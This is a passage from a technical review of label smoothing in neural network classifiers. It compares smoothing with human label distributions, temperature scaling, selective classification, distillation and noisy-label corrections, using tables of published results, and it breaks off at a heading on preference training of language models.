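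When Peterson and colleagues trained networks from scratch on only 9,000 images, using human labels cut the average log loss on official labels from 0.7 to 0.5. With so little data, the human labels probably helped more by reducing overfitting than they hurt by biasing the predictions. A penalty involves the same trade-off.

The mixup column shows that mixup brought two of the four networks most of the way to the result with human labels, although it uses no information about human disagreement. This is a reason to interpret the results that follow with caution.

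### Smoothing measured against human labels

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct test of label smoothing in *Delving Deep into Label Smoothing*. They trained a 29-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of label and measured the average KL divergence between its predictions and the CIFAR-10H distributions.

Online label smoothing replaces the uniform distribution with one learned from the network's predictions. After each pass through the training data, it averages the predictions for the correctly classified images in each class. In the next pass, the target is an equal mixture of this average and the one-hot label. The target for cat images can therefore give more probability to "dog" than to "automobile", although it is the same for every cat image.

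| Training method | Test error | KL from human labels |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 7.18% | 0.297 |
| Uniform label smoothing | 6.81% | 0.187 |
| Online label smoothing | 6.46% | 0.140 |
| Soft bootstrapping | 6.91% | 0.325 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 8.66% | 0.556 |

Both kinds of smoothing moved the predictions closer to the human distributions. Soft bootstrapping, which mixes the network's own prediction into each target, moved the predictions further away even though it reduced the test error.

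Zhang and colleagues counted only the images that each network classified correctly. Each row therefore covers a slightly different set of images and leaves out misclassified images, where overconfidence does the most harm. The results also have no error bars.

### Better class relations or lower confidence?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that online smoothing finds more reasonable relationships between the classes, but lower confidence could explain the same numbers. Uniform smoothing uses targets that contain no class relationships, yet it achieved 70% of the reduction that online smoothing did.

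The averages for CIFAR-10H allow a rough check. Suppose a predictor always identifies the most popular label, gives it probability c, and divides the rest equally among the other nine. Its average divergence from the human distributions is

−0.956 log c − 0.044 log [(1 − c)/9] − 0.148

| Probability c | Average KL from human labels |
|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.146 |
| 0.956 | 0.130 |
| 0.99 | 0.162 |
| 0.999 | 0.255 |
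| 0.9996 | 0.295 |

Changing c alone reproduces the range from one-hot training to online smoothing. At its best, this predictor has a slightly lower divergence than online smoothing, even though it treats a cat as equally similar to a dog and a truck. The calculation covers all 10,000 images, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted only correctly classified ones. Those are probably easier, so the predictor would probably do even better on them. The divergence of 0.140 is therefore not evidence that online smoothing learned useful class relationships, though it may have.

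In online smoothing, half of each target is the one-hot label, so a network that reproduced its targets exactly would halve the probability it gives to the wrong labels on every pass, and the smoothing would gradually fade. Uniform smoothing with ε = 0.1 instead keeps the correct label's target at 0.91, below the human average of 0.956.

A temperature-scaled baseline would help to separate the two explanations. If temperature scaling brought a network trained on one-hot labels as close to the human distributions as the smoothed network, there would be no need to assume that smoothing produces better class relationships. If the smoothed network were still clearly closer, lower confidence alone would not explain the gain.

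Peterson and colleagues also measure "second-best accuracy", which scores the network's second choice. Temperature scaling cannot change that choice, so the measure provides another check. Training on human labels raised second-best accuracy by about 5% on average. Zhang and colleagues don't report second-best accuracy or results for a temperature-scaled network.

### Temperature scaling judged by human labels

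Newer studies test temperature scaling on CIFAR-10H, but they mostly measure calibration error. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), temperature scaling fitted to majority labels left a calibration error of 4.3% for a ResNet-50 and 4.5% for a vision transformer, measured against the human distributions. These errors are close to the 4.4% of votes that do not go to the most popular label. The scaling probably calibrated the models well to the majority labels, but those labels leave out the disagreement between annotators. LS-TS, a variant that needs no extra human annotations, reduced the errors to 1.6% and 2.4%, so a better choice of temperature can remove much of the mismatch in confidence.

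*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a similar objection to calibrating against one-hot labels. It argues that a model that is very confident when annotators are evenly split is not meaningfully calibrated, even if its chosen label matches the majority vote.

*Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* reports a KL divergence of 0.847 for a temperature-scaled model trained on one-hot labels. The model was only 67% accurate, so this result is not comparable with those for Zhang and colleagues' networks, which were about 93% accurate. Its ECE was still only 0.032, lower than the 0.044 for the human distributions when scored against majority labels.

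None of these studies compares a smoothed network with a temperature-scaled one by KL divergence from human labels, so they leave the size of any improvement in class relationships unknown.

In *Confidence-Aware Calibration and Scoring Functions for Curriculum Learning* (2023), smoothing each CIFAR-10H image's label according to human or model confidence gave higher accuracy and lower expected calibration error (ECE) than uniform smoothing. This suggests that uniform smoothing works less well because it treats clear and ambiguous images alike.

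The result of the comparison can also depend on how people give their labels. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, collected a second set of human labels, CIFAR-10S, in which each annotator estimated probabilities for up to two likely classes and ruled out impossible ones. Uniform smoothing had a lower calibration error than training on either set of human labels when evaluated on CIFAR-10H (0.175, against 0.194 and 0.184). Its error was slightly higher than that of training on the new labels when evaluated on CIFAR-10S (0.299 against 0.297). The variation between runs was large enough to account for both differences.

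### Synthetic data with a known p

*Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* approaches the problem through the Bayes error rate, the error rate of a classifier that knows p and always chooses the most probable label. At one input this is R = 1 − max p(k). Smoothing that moves probability α from the observed label to the other K − 1 labels changes the apparent value by

α · |1 − R · K/(K − 1)|

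With two classes and α = 0.1, the predicted shift in the top probability makes an input's true error rate of 5% appear to be 14%, and a true rate of 40% appear to be 42%.

Structural smoothing uses less smoothing where the classes hardly overlap, because the distortion is greatest there. It divides the training inputs into clusters, links neighbouring inputs in a tree, and estimates the overlap in each cluster from the number of links between inputs of different classes. Clusters with more overlap get a higher smoothing rate, while the average rate stays at α.

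The paper tests this on two classes, each a mixture of six Gaussian distributions in two dimensions, with 126 irrelevant features added. The table gives the test error in percent, which was 24.82 without smoothing. The ranges cover five settings of how strongly the smoothing rate varies between clusters, and "reversed" means that clusters with less overlap got more smoothing.

| Average rate α | Uniform | Structural | Reversed |
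|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24.63 | 24.48–24.62 | 24.92–25.73 |
| 0.2 | 25.02 | 24.42–24.68 | 25.26–25.62 |
| 0.3 | 25.67 | 24.55–24.97 | 25.44–26.03 |

Reversing the rates is harmful, which fits the earlier theory that smoothing helps most when labels are uncertain. At α = 0.1, though, the results for no smoothing, uniform smoothing and structural smoothing differ by about as much as results vary between runs.

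These error rates don't measure how far the predictions are from p. The formula for the data gives p at every input, so computing KL(p‖q) would have taken little extra work, but the paper uses the known densities only to check its estimates of the Bayes error. On real images it also reports log loss, where varying the smoothing rate improved little on uniform smoothing. For a CIFAR-10 network with batch normalisation, uniform smoothing at 0.1 cut the log loss from 0.843 to 0.524, and structural smoothing cut it to 0.521.

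The experiments with known probabilities described earlier also did not directly measure KL(p‖q) for a neural network trained with label smoothing, the confidence penalty or an ℓ2 penalty. Novello and Tonello did not test these penalties, and the one-dimensional ℓ2 experiments measured only calibration error. The case that these penalties bring individual predictions closer to a known p therefore rests on theory for simple models and on held-out log loss.

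### Human and model uncertainty in 2026

Two studies from 2026 compare the uncertainty of networks with that of people, but neither used label smoothing in that comparison. For *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) collected new labels for about 3,000 MNIST digits and 2,500 artificial ones from Ambiguous-MNIST. About six people judged each image, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9.

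They then trained small networks with plain cross-entropy on different labels. This separates the benefit of a corrected majority label from the benefit of keeping the annotators' disagreement. The table gives the KL divergence from the human distributions for LeNet, a small convolutional network, on test images where the annotators agreed and where they disagreed.

| Training labels | MNIST, agreed | MNIST, disagreed | Ambiguous-MNIST, agreed | Ambiguous-MNIST, disagreed |
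|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.178 | 2.214 | 0.529 | 1.612 |
| New majority label | 0.175 | 1.661 | 0.266 | 0.905 |
| Human proportions | 0.181 | 0.669 | 0.262 | 0.479 |

Replacing the majority label with the human proportions cut the divergence by 60% on disputed MNIST digits and left it almost unchanged on the others. Uniform smoothing cannot be this selective, because at its population minimum with ε = 0.1 and ten classes, it adds 0.094 to the divergence on every image whose label is certain.

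The artificial digits also show that soft labels can be worse training targets than one-hot labels. A generator made each image by blending two digits, and an existing MNIST classifier supplied its label probabilities. These probabilities are one model's estimates, unlike those for Gaussian data, which follow from a formula. The classifier's most probable label differed from the human majority label on about a third of the images. Networks trained on the classifier's probabilities made predictions further from the human distributions than networks trained on one-hot majority labels.

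Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained networks both to classify CIFAR-10 images and model which images are likely. They varied the balance from 0 (only classifying) to 1 (only modelling the images). The predictions came closest to the CIFAR-10H distributions at 0.8. They avoided label smoothing in this test to keep the comparison with ordinary classifiers fair. They used it only in a separate experiment on judging how glossy surfaces look, where a rate of 0.05 stabilised training. The ordinary classifiers had no temperature scaling, so lower confidence could again explain part of the result.

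They also treat 0.55 nats, the cross-entropy between independent groups of people, as the best score a model could be expected to reach, although Peterson and colleagues' fine-tuned PyramidNet reached 0.28 and the true minimum, estimated from the average entropy of the human distributions, is about 0.15. The score between two groups is a poor limit because a small group often gives no votes to a label that someone in the other group chose, and cross-entropy penalises such zeros heavily.

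## Effects on the ranking of confident predictions

A hospital that passes its classifier's least certain diagnoses to a doctor needs confidence to be lowest on the predictions most likely to be wrong, but the probabilities themselves can be inaccurate. Trained networks tend to rank their predictions worse with label smoothing than without it. In theory, smoothing does not harm the ranking, because its population minimiser keeps inputs in the order of their top probabilities.

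### Selective classification

A selective classifier classifies an input only when its confidence, usually the highest predicted probability, exceeds a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it classifies, and risk is the error rate on those inputs. If it classifies 600 of 1,000 images and gets 12 wrong, its coverage is 60% and its risk is 2%. Plotting risk against coverage as the threshold varies gives a risk–coverage curve.

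If q equals p, ranking inputs by top probability gives the lowest possible risk at every coverage. Ranking by any increasing function of the top probability gives the same risk-coverage curve. Xia and colleagues point out that raising every top probability to the 1,000th power would ruin calibration but not change selective classification.

The experiments used two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer (ViT-S), and a network that labelled each pixel in the Cityscapes street photographs. Each was trained from scratch at different smoothing rates, with nothing else changed. Smoothing could slightly lower the error rate when every prediction was accepted. As the least confident predictions were rejected, however, the smoothed networks soon had a higher error rate on the rest, and stronger smoothing did more damage. When the error rate on accepted predictions was limited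 to 1%, every smoothed ImageNet network had to reject almost all of its predictions. In one street scene, a smoothed network mistook part of a pavement for road with extremely high confidence, while the unsmoothed network made the same mistake with much more uncertainty.

The ranking worsened more on unfamiliar images. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes. The networks had not trained on the sketches. The table gives the error rates for the most confident 10% of predictions.

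| Smoothing rate | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, sketches | ViT-S, photographs | ViT-S, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 6.4% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 17.8% | 1.9% | 11.9% |
| 0.2 | 3.3% | 24.1% | 2.5% | 13.9% |
| 0.3 | 3.8% | 27.4% | 3.3% | 20.0% |

The number of sketches in the ResNet-50's top tenth also more than doubled, from 1,148 without smoothing to 2,362 at ε = 0.3. Smaller tests on tabular data and film reviews showed the same trend, though the tabular test sets contained too few errors for precise curves. Many published ImageNet models use smoothing by default, sometimes without the paper mentioning it. Xia and colleagues suggest this is one reason some very accurate models did badly in earlier comparisons of selective classification.

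### Calibration and refinement

Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021) had already found the same conflict with a different measure, in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement*. Refinement is the separation between the confidence of correct and incorrect predictions. They measured it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The table gives the ECE, with AUROC in parentheses. CUB-200 is a set of bird photographs in 200 classes.

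| Data and network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.048 (0.909) | 0.039 (0.760) | 0.043 (0.883) |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 0.028 (0.921) | 0.028 (0.736) | 0.022 (0.928) |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 0.085 (0.871) | 0.082 (0.814) | 0.061 (0.868) |
| CUB-200, ResNet-50 | 0.067 (0.870) | 0.044 (0.861) | 0.040 (0.863) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.034 (0.868) | 0.059 (0.851) | 0.020 (0.864) |

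For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, smoothing cut the ECE by a fifth but lowered the AUROC from 0.909 to 0.760. Refinement fell much less on ImageNet, where smoothing also made calibration worse. Singh and colleagues suspect the difference comes from overfitting, since the unsmoothed network classified only about 78% of its ImageNet training images correctly, compared with over 99% on CIFAR.

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the confidence penalty reduced refinement only slightly. We would expect the opposite from the minimisers, since only the confidence penalty's minimiser can change the order of inputs. But they think the effect may have been small because their penalty was weak.

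The paper's explanation is only partly convincing. It correctly argues that if a classifier is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so lowering all confidences reduces the ECE even if correct and incorrect predictions are no better separated. The paper then replaces the accuracy with a formula based on AUROC to show that better refinement lowers the ECE. This second step fails because the formula gives an accuracy of 0.55 for the VGG-16 network instead of 0.94. Lower confidence alone also can't explain the loss of refinement, because lowering every confidence with the same increasing function leaves AUROC unchanged.

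Smoothing can also bring predictions closer to human label distributions without improving how they rank examples by uncertainty. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), smoothing with ε = 0.2 reduced the KL divergence from those distributions from 0.226 to 0.175. The correlation between model entropy and annotator entropy was 0.487 without smoothing and between 0.446 and 0.489 with it.

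### Why the order changes

Xia and colleagues look for the cause in the gradients. For the expected loss at one input, the smoothed gradient for logit k minus the ordinary one is

ε · (p(k) − 1/K)

For the label the network chooses, p(k) is the probability that the prediction is correct. Smoothing therefore pushes the top logit down harder when the prediction is more likely to be correct. With 1,000 classes and ε = 0.1, the extra push is 0.095 for a prediction with a 95% chance of being correct and 0.030 for one with a 30% chance.

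At the population minimum this imbalance is harmless, since it is what turns p into (1 − ε)p + εu. It can spoil the ranking only if the network has not reached the minimum and gives similar confidence to predictions with different chances of being right. Suppose there are ten classes and ε = 0.1, and two inputs both have a top probability of 0.8, but the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5. Without smoothing, the gradients for the top logit are −0.10 and 0.30, so training raises the first logit and lowers the second. With smoothing they are −0.02 and 0.34. Training still separates the two inputs in the right order, but the difference between the gradients shrinks from 0.40 to 0.36.

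A correction one-tenth weaker seems too small to explain a doubling or tripling of confident errors, so compression of the logits probably contributes. With two classes, true probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95 correspond to logit differences of 4.60 and 2.94 under cross-entropy, but 2.77 and 2.25 under smoothing with ε = 0.1. If each logit difference had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the two inputs would be ranked in the wrong order 1% of the time under cross-entropy and 23% of the time under smoothing. Smoothing may also reduce the random errors, so the real gap between these rates could be smaller.

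### Logit normalisation

The remedy that Xia and colleagues recommend leaves the network as it is and replaces the top probability with another score. Cattelan and Silva had proposed it in 2024 without fully explaining why it helped only some models. One subtracts the average logit from each logit to get c(k), then computes

maxₖ c(k) / (Σₖ |c(k)|ʳ)^(1/r)

and chooses the exponent r, from 1 to 8, on validation data. This brought the risk–coverage curves of the smoothed networks close to those of the unsmoothed ones, and kept any gain in accuracy at full coverage. It made little difference to networks trained on plain cross-entropy.

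Xia and colleagues found that, among predictions with the same top probability, smoothed networks had higher top logits when they were wrong than when they were right. Unsmoothed networks showed hardly any such difference. They also prove that adding a constant to a set of positive logits lowers the normalised score but leaves the softmax output unchanged. The proof does not cover the version of the score they used, which subtracts the average logit and so removes any such constant.

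The divergence form of label smoothing suggests a better explanation. For the top label,

c(top) = log q(top) + log K + KL(u‖q)

At a given top probability, the centred logit is lowest when the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes. Smoothing trains the network towards an even spread, so an uneven one is a sign that the network has fitted the input poorly. Take two predictions over ten classes, both with a top probability of 0.6. The first divides the rest equally, while the second gives 0.36 to one class and 0.005 to each of the other eight. Their centred top logits are 2.34 and 3.88, and with r = 2 their normalised scores are 0.95 and 0.68. Normalisation therefore ranks the first prediction higher, although both have the same softmax confidence.

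With two classes, the centred logits are a and −a, so every input gets the same score and the score cannot rank them. The score is also not a probability, so it does not bring q closer to p. It can fail even with many classes. For example, in one Cityscapes scene a large mislabelled area kept its high confidence.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives a general test of whether a ranking can be improved. The test compares two predictions of the classifier's loss, one by a second model trained to predict it from the input and one based on the classifier's own entropy. If no second model beats the entropy-based prediction by more than A, the ranking error is at most √(2A) at every coverage. A large advantage for the second model does not prove that a smoothed network ranks poorly, although the paper treats it as proof, because at the population minimum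 smoothing makes the entropy a biased estimate of the loss even though the ranking is perfect.

### MaxSup

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, trace the problem to the training examples that a network gets wrong. They write the smoothed loss as cross-entropy plus

ε · [z(y) − average of all logits] = (ε/K) · Σₖ [z(y) − z(k)]

Logits below that of the observed label make positive contributions, which discourage overconfidence. Logits above it make negative contributions, which lower the loss further as their gap from the observed label's logit widens. If the smudged digit has logits (4, 1, 0) for 4, 9 and 7 and the label is 9, the sum is 1 − 3 = −2. At ε = 0.1 the added term is −0.067, and it falls further as the logit for 4 rises.

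Zhou and colleagues call this part error amplification, which overstates the effect. Cross-entropy pushes the logit for 4 down with a gradient of 0.936, and smoothing reduces this only to 0.903. A network that ranks 4 first here is also not wrong, because 4 is the most probable label, even though the label is 9 one time in five.

MaxSup, an alternative to label smoothing, replaces z(y) in the added term with the largest logit, so the penalty always applies to the class the network predicts. The table gives the average ImageNet accuracy for several networks.

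| Network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | MaxSup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.1% | 69.5% | 70.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.4% | 76.9% | 77.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 76.0% | 77.4% | 78.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.4% | 71.6% | 72.1% |
| DeiT-Small | 74.4% | 76.1% | 76.5% |

The standard deviations are below 0.2 points, so the gains over smoothing are small but probably real. An ablation on DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, gives weaker support to the explanation. Training with only the error-amplifying part lowered accuracy from 74.2% to about 73.7%, but removing that part from label smoothing raised it only from 75.91% to 75.98%.

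MaxSup also preserved more of what the network had learned about its inputs than label smoothing did. Zhou and colleagues froze networks trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear classifier to their features to sort CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 81.4% for networks trained with plain cross-entropy, 81.0% with MaxSup, 74.6% with label smoothing and 72.4% with an ℓ2 penalty on the logits.

As an estimator of p, however, MaxSup is more biased than label smoothing. Minimising its expected loss takes ε from the top label's probability and spreads it evenly over all K labels. For the smudged digit at ε = 0.1, this gives (0.633, 0.233, 0.133), with an excess log loss of 0.010, compared with 0.004 for label smoothing. If the probabilities of the top two labels differ by less than ε, MaxSup makes them equal. For example, (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) becomes (0.458, 0.458, 0.083). Label smoothing makes unequal probabilities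 equal only when ε is 1.

Zhou and colleagues report no risk–coverage curves, so it remains unclear whether MaxSup improves the ranking. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, MaxSup had a slightly lower ECE than label smoothing (0.145 against 0.158) but a higher log loss (1.770 against 1.476).

### Do smoothed teachers harm their students?

The probabilities of the wrong labels also matter in distillation, where a student network learns from a teacher's output. Engineers often divide the logits of both networks by a temperature T before the softmax, because a higher T gives the teacher's small probabilities more influence on the student's training.

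In the MNIST experiment of Müller and colleagues, smoothing improved the teacher but harmed the student. This was not a clean comparison, because only the unsmoothed teacher used dropout. They also distilled a ResNet-56 into an AlexNet on CIFAR-10. The teacher's accuracy rose with ε up to 0.6, but students of smoothed teachers did no better, and sometimes worse, than an AlexNet trained directly on smoothed labels. All the students of unsmoothed teachers did better than that AlexNet.

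Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, came to the opposite conclusion. On ImageNet, smoothing left the accuracy of a ResNet-50 teacher at 76.1% but raised that of a ResNet-50 student from 76.3% to 77.1%. They agree that smoothing removes differences between images of the same class, but think this matters little because smoothing also moves similar classes, such as toy and miniature poodles, further apart, and those classes are the hardest for a student to classify.

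Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, attribute the disagreement to temperature. The table shows student accuracy, first with a ResNet-50 teacher trained without label smoothing and then with one trained with label smoothing at ε = 0.1.

| Data and student | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 71.5 → 71.6 | 71.3 → 68.4 | 69.6 → 66.6 |
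| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.5 → 77.0 | 76.2 → 76.1 | 75.4 → 75.8 |
| CUB-200, ResNet-18 | 80.2 → 80.9 | 80.8 → 80.4 | 80.8 → 78.2 |
| CUB-200, ResNet-50 | 82.9 → 83.7 | 82.5 → 83.4 | 82.1 → 82.1 |
| CUB-200, MobileNetV2 | 81.1 → 81.7 | 81.9 → 80.6 | 81.3 → 79.0 |

The smoothed teacher was better for every student at T = 1 and much worse for the smaller students at T = 3. The ResNet-50 students fit this pattern less well, since smoothing still helped on ImageNet at T = 3. In a fairer comparison, which uses the best temperature for each teacher, smoothing helps the ResNet-50 students by 0.5 and 0.8 points and changes the results of the three smaller students by less than 0.2 points in either direction.

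Temperature does not fully settle the dispute, because Müller and colleagues used T = 1 for their smoothed CIFAR-10 teachers and still found that distilling from them was no better than training the student directly with label smoothing.

Chandrasegaran and colleagues attribute the harm at high temperatures to "systematic diffusion". Raising T brings the probabilities of similar classes closer to that of the correct class, so the student's internal representations of those classes move closer together, which undoes the separation that smoothing had produced. The many dissimilar classes may matter too. If a teacher with 1,000 classes matched its smoothed target exactly, it would give the correct class a probability of 0.90 at T = 1 but only 0.09 at T = 2. Each wrong class would still have less than 0.001, but together they would have 0.91.

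Because distillation and smoothing both train on soft labels, some researchers have proposed that distillation works mainly as a kind of smoothing. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds that the two give similar gains on the full CIFAR data sets, but that only distillation makes good use of the examples when the student has less data. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that distillation during language-model pretraining helps most on tokens that are hard to predict, and argues that smoothing helps most on easy ones. The paper measured the first pattern but derived the second from the formula log V − H, where V is the vocabulary size and H the entropy. This formula is the confidence penalty's KL(q‖u), so it does not describe label smoothing exactly.

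## Noisy labels and methods for recovering the true probabilities

Random errors in the training labels flatten the learned probabilities in the same way as label smoothing. Let p now describe the correct labels, and p̃ the labels in the training set, errors included. If annotators replace the correct label with one of the K − 1 others, picked at random, in a fraction ρ of cases, then

p̃(k) = (1 − ρ) · p(k) + [ρ/(K − 1)] · [1 − p(k)] = (1 − ν) · p(k) + ν/K, with ν = Kρ/(K − 1)

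This is the smoothing minimiser with ν in place of ε. On noisy labels, a flattened distribution therefore already minimises plain cross-entropy, and smoothing flattens it further. With two classes and 10% of labels flipped, plain cross-entropy gives a class that is certain a probability of 0.9. Smoothing equivalent to the same flip rate (ε = 0.2 in the original convention) lowers it to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

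Neither step changes which label is most probable if ρ is below (K − 1)/K. Novello and Tonello (2025) conclude in *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* that cross-entropy is robust to uniform noise, contrary to several earlier papers. But their proof assumes that training reaches the population optimum. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, a network trained with cross-entropy was 86.3% accurate with 20% noise but only 59.3% with 80% noise. Since the optimum would give the same labels in both cases, the drop must come from limited data and imperfect training.

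### Why smoothing can still help accuracy

A flexible network can memorise wrong labels, and label smoothing reduces this. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, corrupted 20% of the CIFAR-100 training labels and trained a ResNet-32. Without smoothing, the network gave 39.9% of the mislabelled images their correct label and repeated the wrong label for 17.9%. With ε = 0.2, these figures changed to 53.0% and 8.3%. Accuracy on the correctly labelled training images rose from 86.8% to 88.3%. On ImageNet with the same amount of noise, the best smoothing rate raised test accuracy from 70.9% to 71.6%.

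Lukasik and colleagues attribute the benefit of smoothing to shrinkage. For a linear model trained with squared error on centred features, smoothing multiplies every weight by 1 − ε. This cannot improve accuracy, because shrinking all the scores by the same factor leaves the predicted label unchanged. Their logistic regression example is more convincing. They took two Gaussian classes and mislabelled 5% of one as the other, which pulled the decision boundary towards the mislabelled class. Smoothing and an ℓ2 penalty each moved it back.

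Shoham and colleagues offer another explanation, based on symmetric losses. A loss is symmetric if its sum over all K possible labels is the same for every prediction. Uniform noise turns the expected loss L into (1 − ν) · L plus ν/K times that sum. If the sum is constant, the noise does not move the minimum, even for a model that cannot represent p. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, but it approaches symmetry as the weight of an output penalty goes to infinity. We can conclude little from this limit about ε = 0.1, and they only sketch the argument for label smoothing and the confidence penalty. The theorem also concerns only which label the model chooses, because the predicted probabilities become uniform in this limit.

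Smoothing also seems to help distillation when labels are noisy. In Lukasik and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, using a smoothed teacher raised student accuracy by 0.5 points for one network and 1.3 for another. They report gains of 6.5 and 9.1 points on CIFAR-10, but the baseline there is doubtful because its accuracies, 80.44% and 77.98%, are identical to those they give elsewhere for networks trained without distillation.

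### Negative smoothing and loss correction

To cancel the noise, smoothing has to satisfy (1 − ε)(1 − ν) = 1, which gives a negative rate:

ε = −ν/(1 − ν)

With two classes and 10% of labels flipped, ε is −0.25 and the training target is (1.125, −0.125). If the correct label has a true probability of 1, its average target is also 1 (0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125).

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, allow that some smoothing may help even with clean labels. If ε\* is the best smoothing rate without noise, the best rate with noise is (ε\* − ν)/(1 − ν), which is positive when ν is below ε\* and negative when ν is above it. They tested the formula with ε\* = 0 on artificial two-class waveform data. A classifier trained on clean labels had a loss of 0.180. With 10% of labels flipped, the loss was 0.406 under plain cross-entropy and 0.198 at ε = −0.25.

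However, the loss was −28 at ε = −0.67 and about −62,000 at ε = −1.5. As derived earlier, the expected loss at a negative rate has a minimum only if every label's probability is above |ε|/[K(1 + |ε|)]. At the rate that cancels the noise, this threshold equals ν/K, the probability that noise gives to an impossible label. At a more negative rate, the expected loss therefore has no minimum wherever the correct label is certain. Even the rate that cancels the noise is unsafe on a finite training set, because the loss on each example has no lower limit. Xia and colleagues raise this objection to negative smoothing and could not reproduce Wei and colleagues' experiments.

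Those experiments measured accuracy on CIFAR images with uniform noise. The table gives the best result for each sign, with the rate in parentheses. The formula's rate assumes ε\* = 0.

| Data and flip rate | Formula's rate | No smoothing | Best positive rate | Best negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | −0.29 | 85.1% | 88.9% (0.8) | 88.9% (−6) |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | −2.0 | 75.3% | 74.2% (0.4) | 77.4% (−6) |
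| CIFAR-100, 40% | −0.68 | 48.0% | 54.3% (0.4) | 58.4% (−4) |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | −1.5 | 38.1% | 41.6% (0.4) | 46.5% (−6) |

Negative rates did better at high noise, but Wei and colleagues tried six negative rates and only three positive ones, which gave the negative rates an advantage. The best rates were also far more negative than those the formula gives. In three of the four rows, both positive and negative rates helped, which the formula cannot explain. Any rate that leaves the labels in the right order gives the same accuracy at the population minimum, so these gains must come from the way the networks train. Preventing memorisation apparently matters more than correcting the bias on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise. In another comparison there, negative smoothing reached 84.9%, while early-learning regularisation, which keeps predictions close to those the network made early in training, reached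 91.3%.

Negative smoothing at the rate that cancels uniform noise is identical to an older method, backward correction, which multiplies the vector of losses by the inverse of the matrix of flip probabilities. Forward correction avoids negative targets by applying the noise to the network's output instead:

−log [(1 − ν) · q(y) + ν/K]

The expected loss is smallest when the bracket equals p̃, which happens when q = p. The loss also never exceeds log(K/ν), so one wrong label has limited influence. Lukasik and colleagues compared the methods with 20% noise, setting ν or ε to 0.1. The table gives test accuracy.

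| Data and network | No correction | Smoothing | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 80.8% | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 57.1% | 60.7% | 61.3% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 54.9% | 59.0% | 60.0% | 52.3% |

All three methods improved with larger settings, and forward correction then did best overall. On ImageNet it reached 73.4%, about two percentage points more than label smoothing.

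The corrections worsened calibration on clean test images, although in theory they remove the bias. For the ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100, the ECE was 0.111 without correction, 0.108 with smoothing at 0.1, 0.153 with forward correction and 0.214 with backward correction. The corrections sharpen predictions, which harms calibration if the network has memorised its labels and is already too confident. Smoothing at 0.2 raised the ECE to 0.156, so smoothing helped only at a low rate.

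All these corrections require the flip rates, which one can estimate from inputs whose correct label is certain, because p̃ at such an input consists of the flip probabilities. When Lukasik and colleagues estimated the rates from a trained network's most confident outputs, forward correction barely changed accuracy on CIFAR-100 (57.3% against 57.1%). Real annotators also make more mistakes on ambiguous images, which a single set of flip rates cannot describe.

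### Correcting the output after training

One can also train on the noisy labels as they are and correct the output afterwards. Novello and Tonello consider noise that turns any other label into label i with probability e(i). The network then learns

p̃(i) = [1 − Σⱼ e(j)] · p(i) + e(i)

Unlike uniform noise, this noise can change the most probable label. Suppose e = (0.1, 0.3) and an input has p = (0.6, 0.4). The network learns (0.46, 0.54) and predicts the wrong class. Novello and Tonello's correction subtracts e(i), which gives (0.36, 0.24) and restores the right prediction. They stop there because accuracy depends only on which class is predicted. Dividing the result by 1 − Σⱼ e(j), which is 0.6 here, recovers p = (0.6, 0.4).

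They tested the subtraction with these flip rates on a breast-cancer data set. For the version of their method equivalent to cross-entropy, accuracy rose from 92.1% to 95.6%, compared with 98.2% for training on clean labels. On CIFAR-10, the correction improved all three of their objectives by 0.6 to 1.0 points when the noise was high. When the noise was low, one objective improved by 0.2 points and the other two got worse by 0.3 and 0.4 points. They did not measure the accuracy of the corrected probabilities.

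### Preference training of language models

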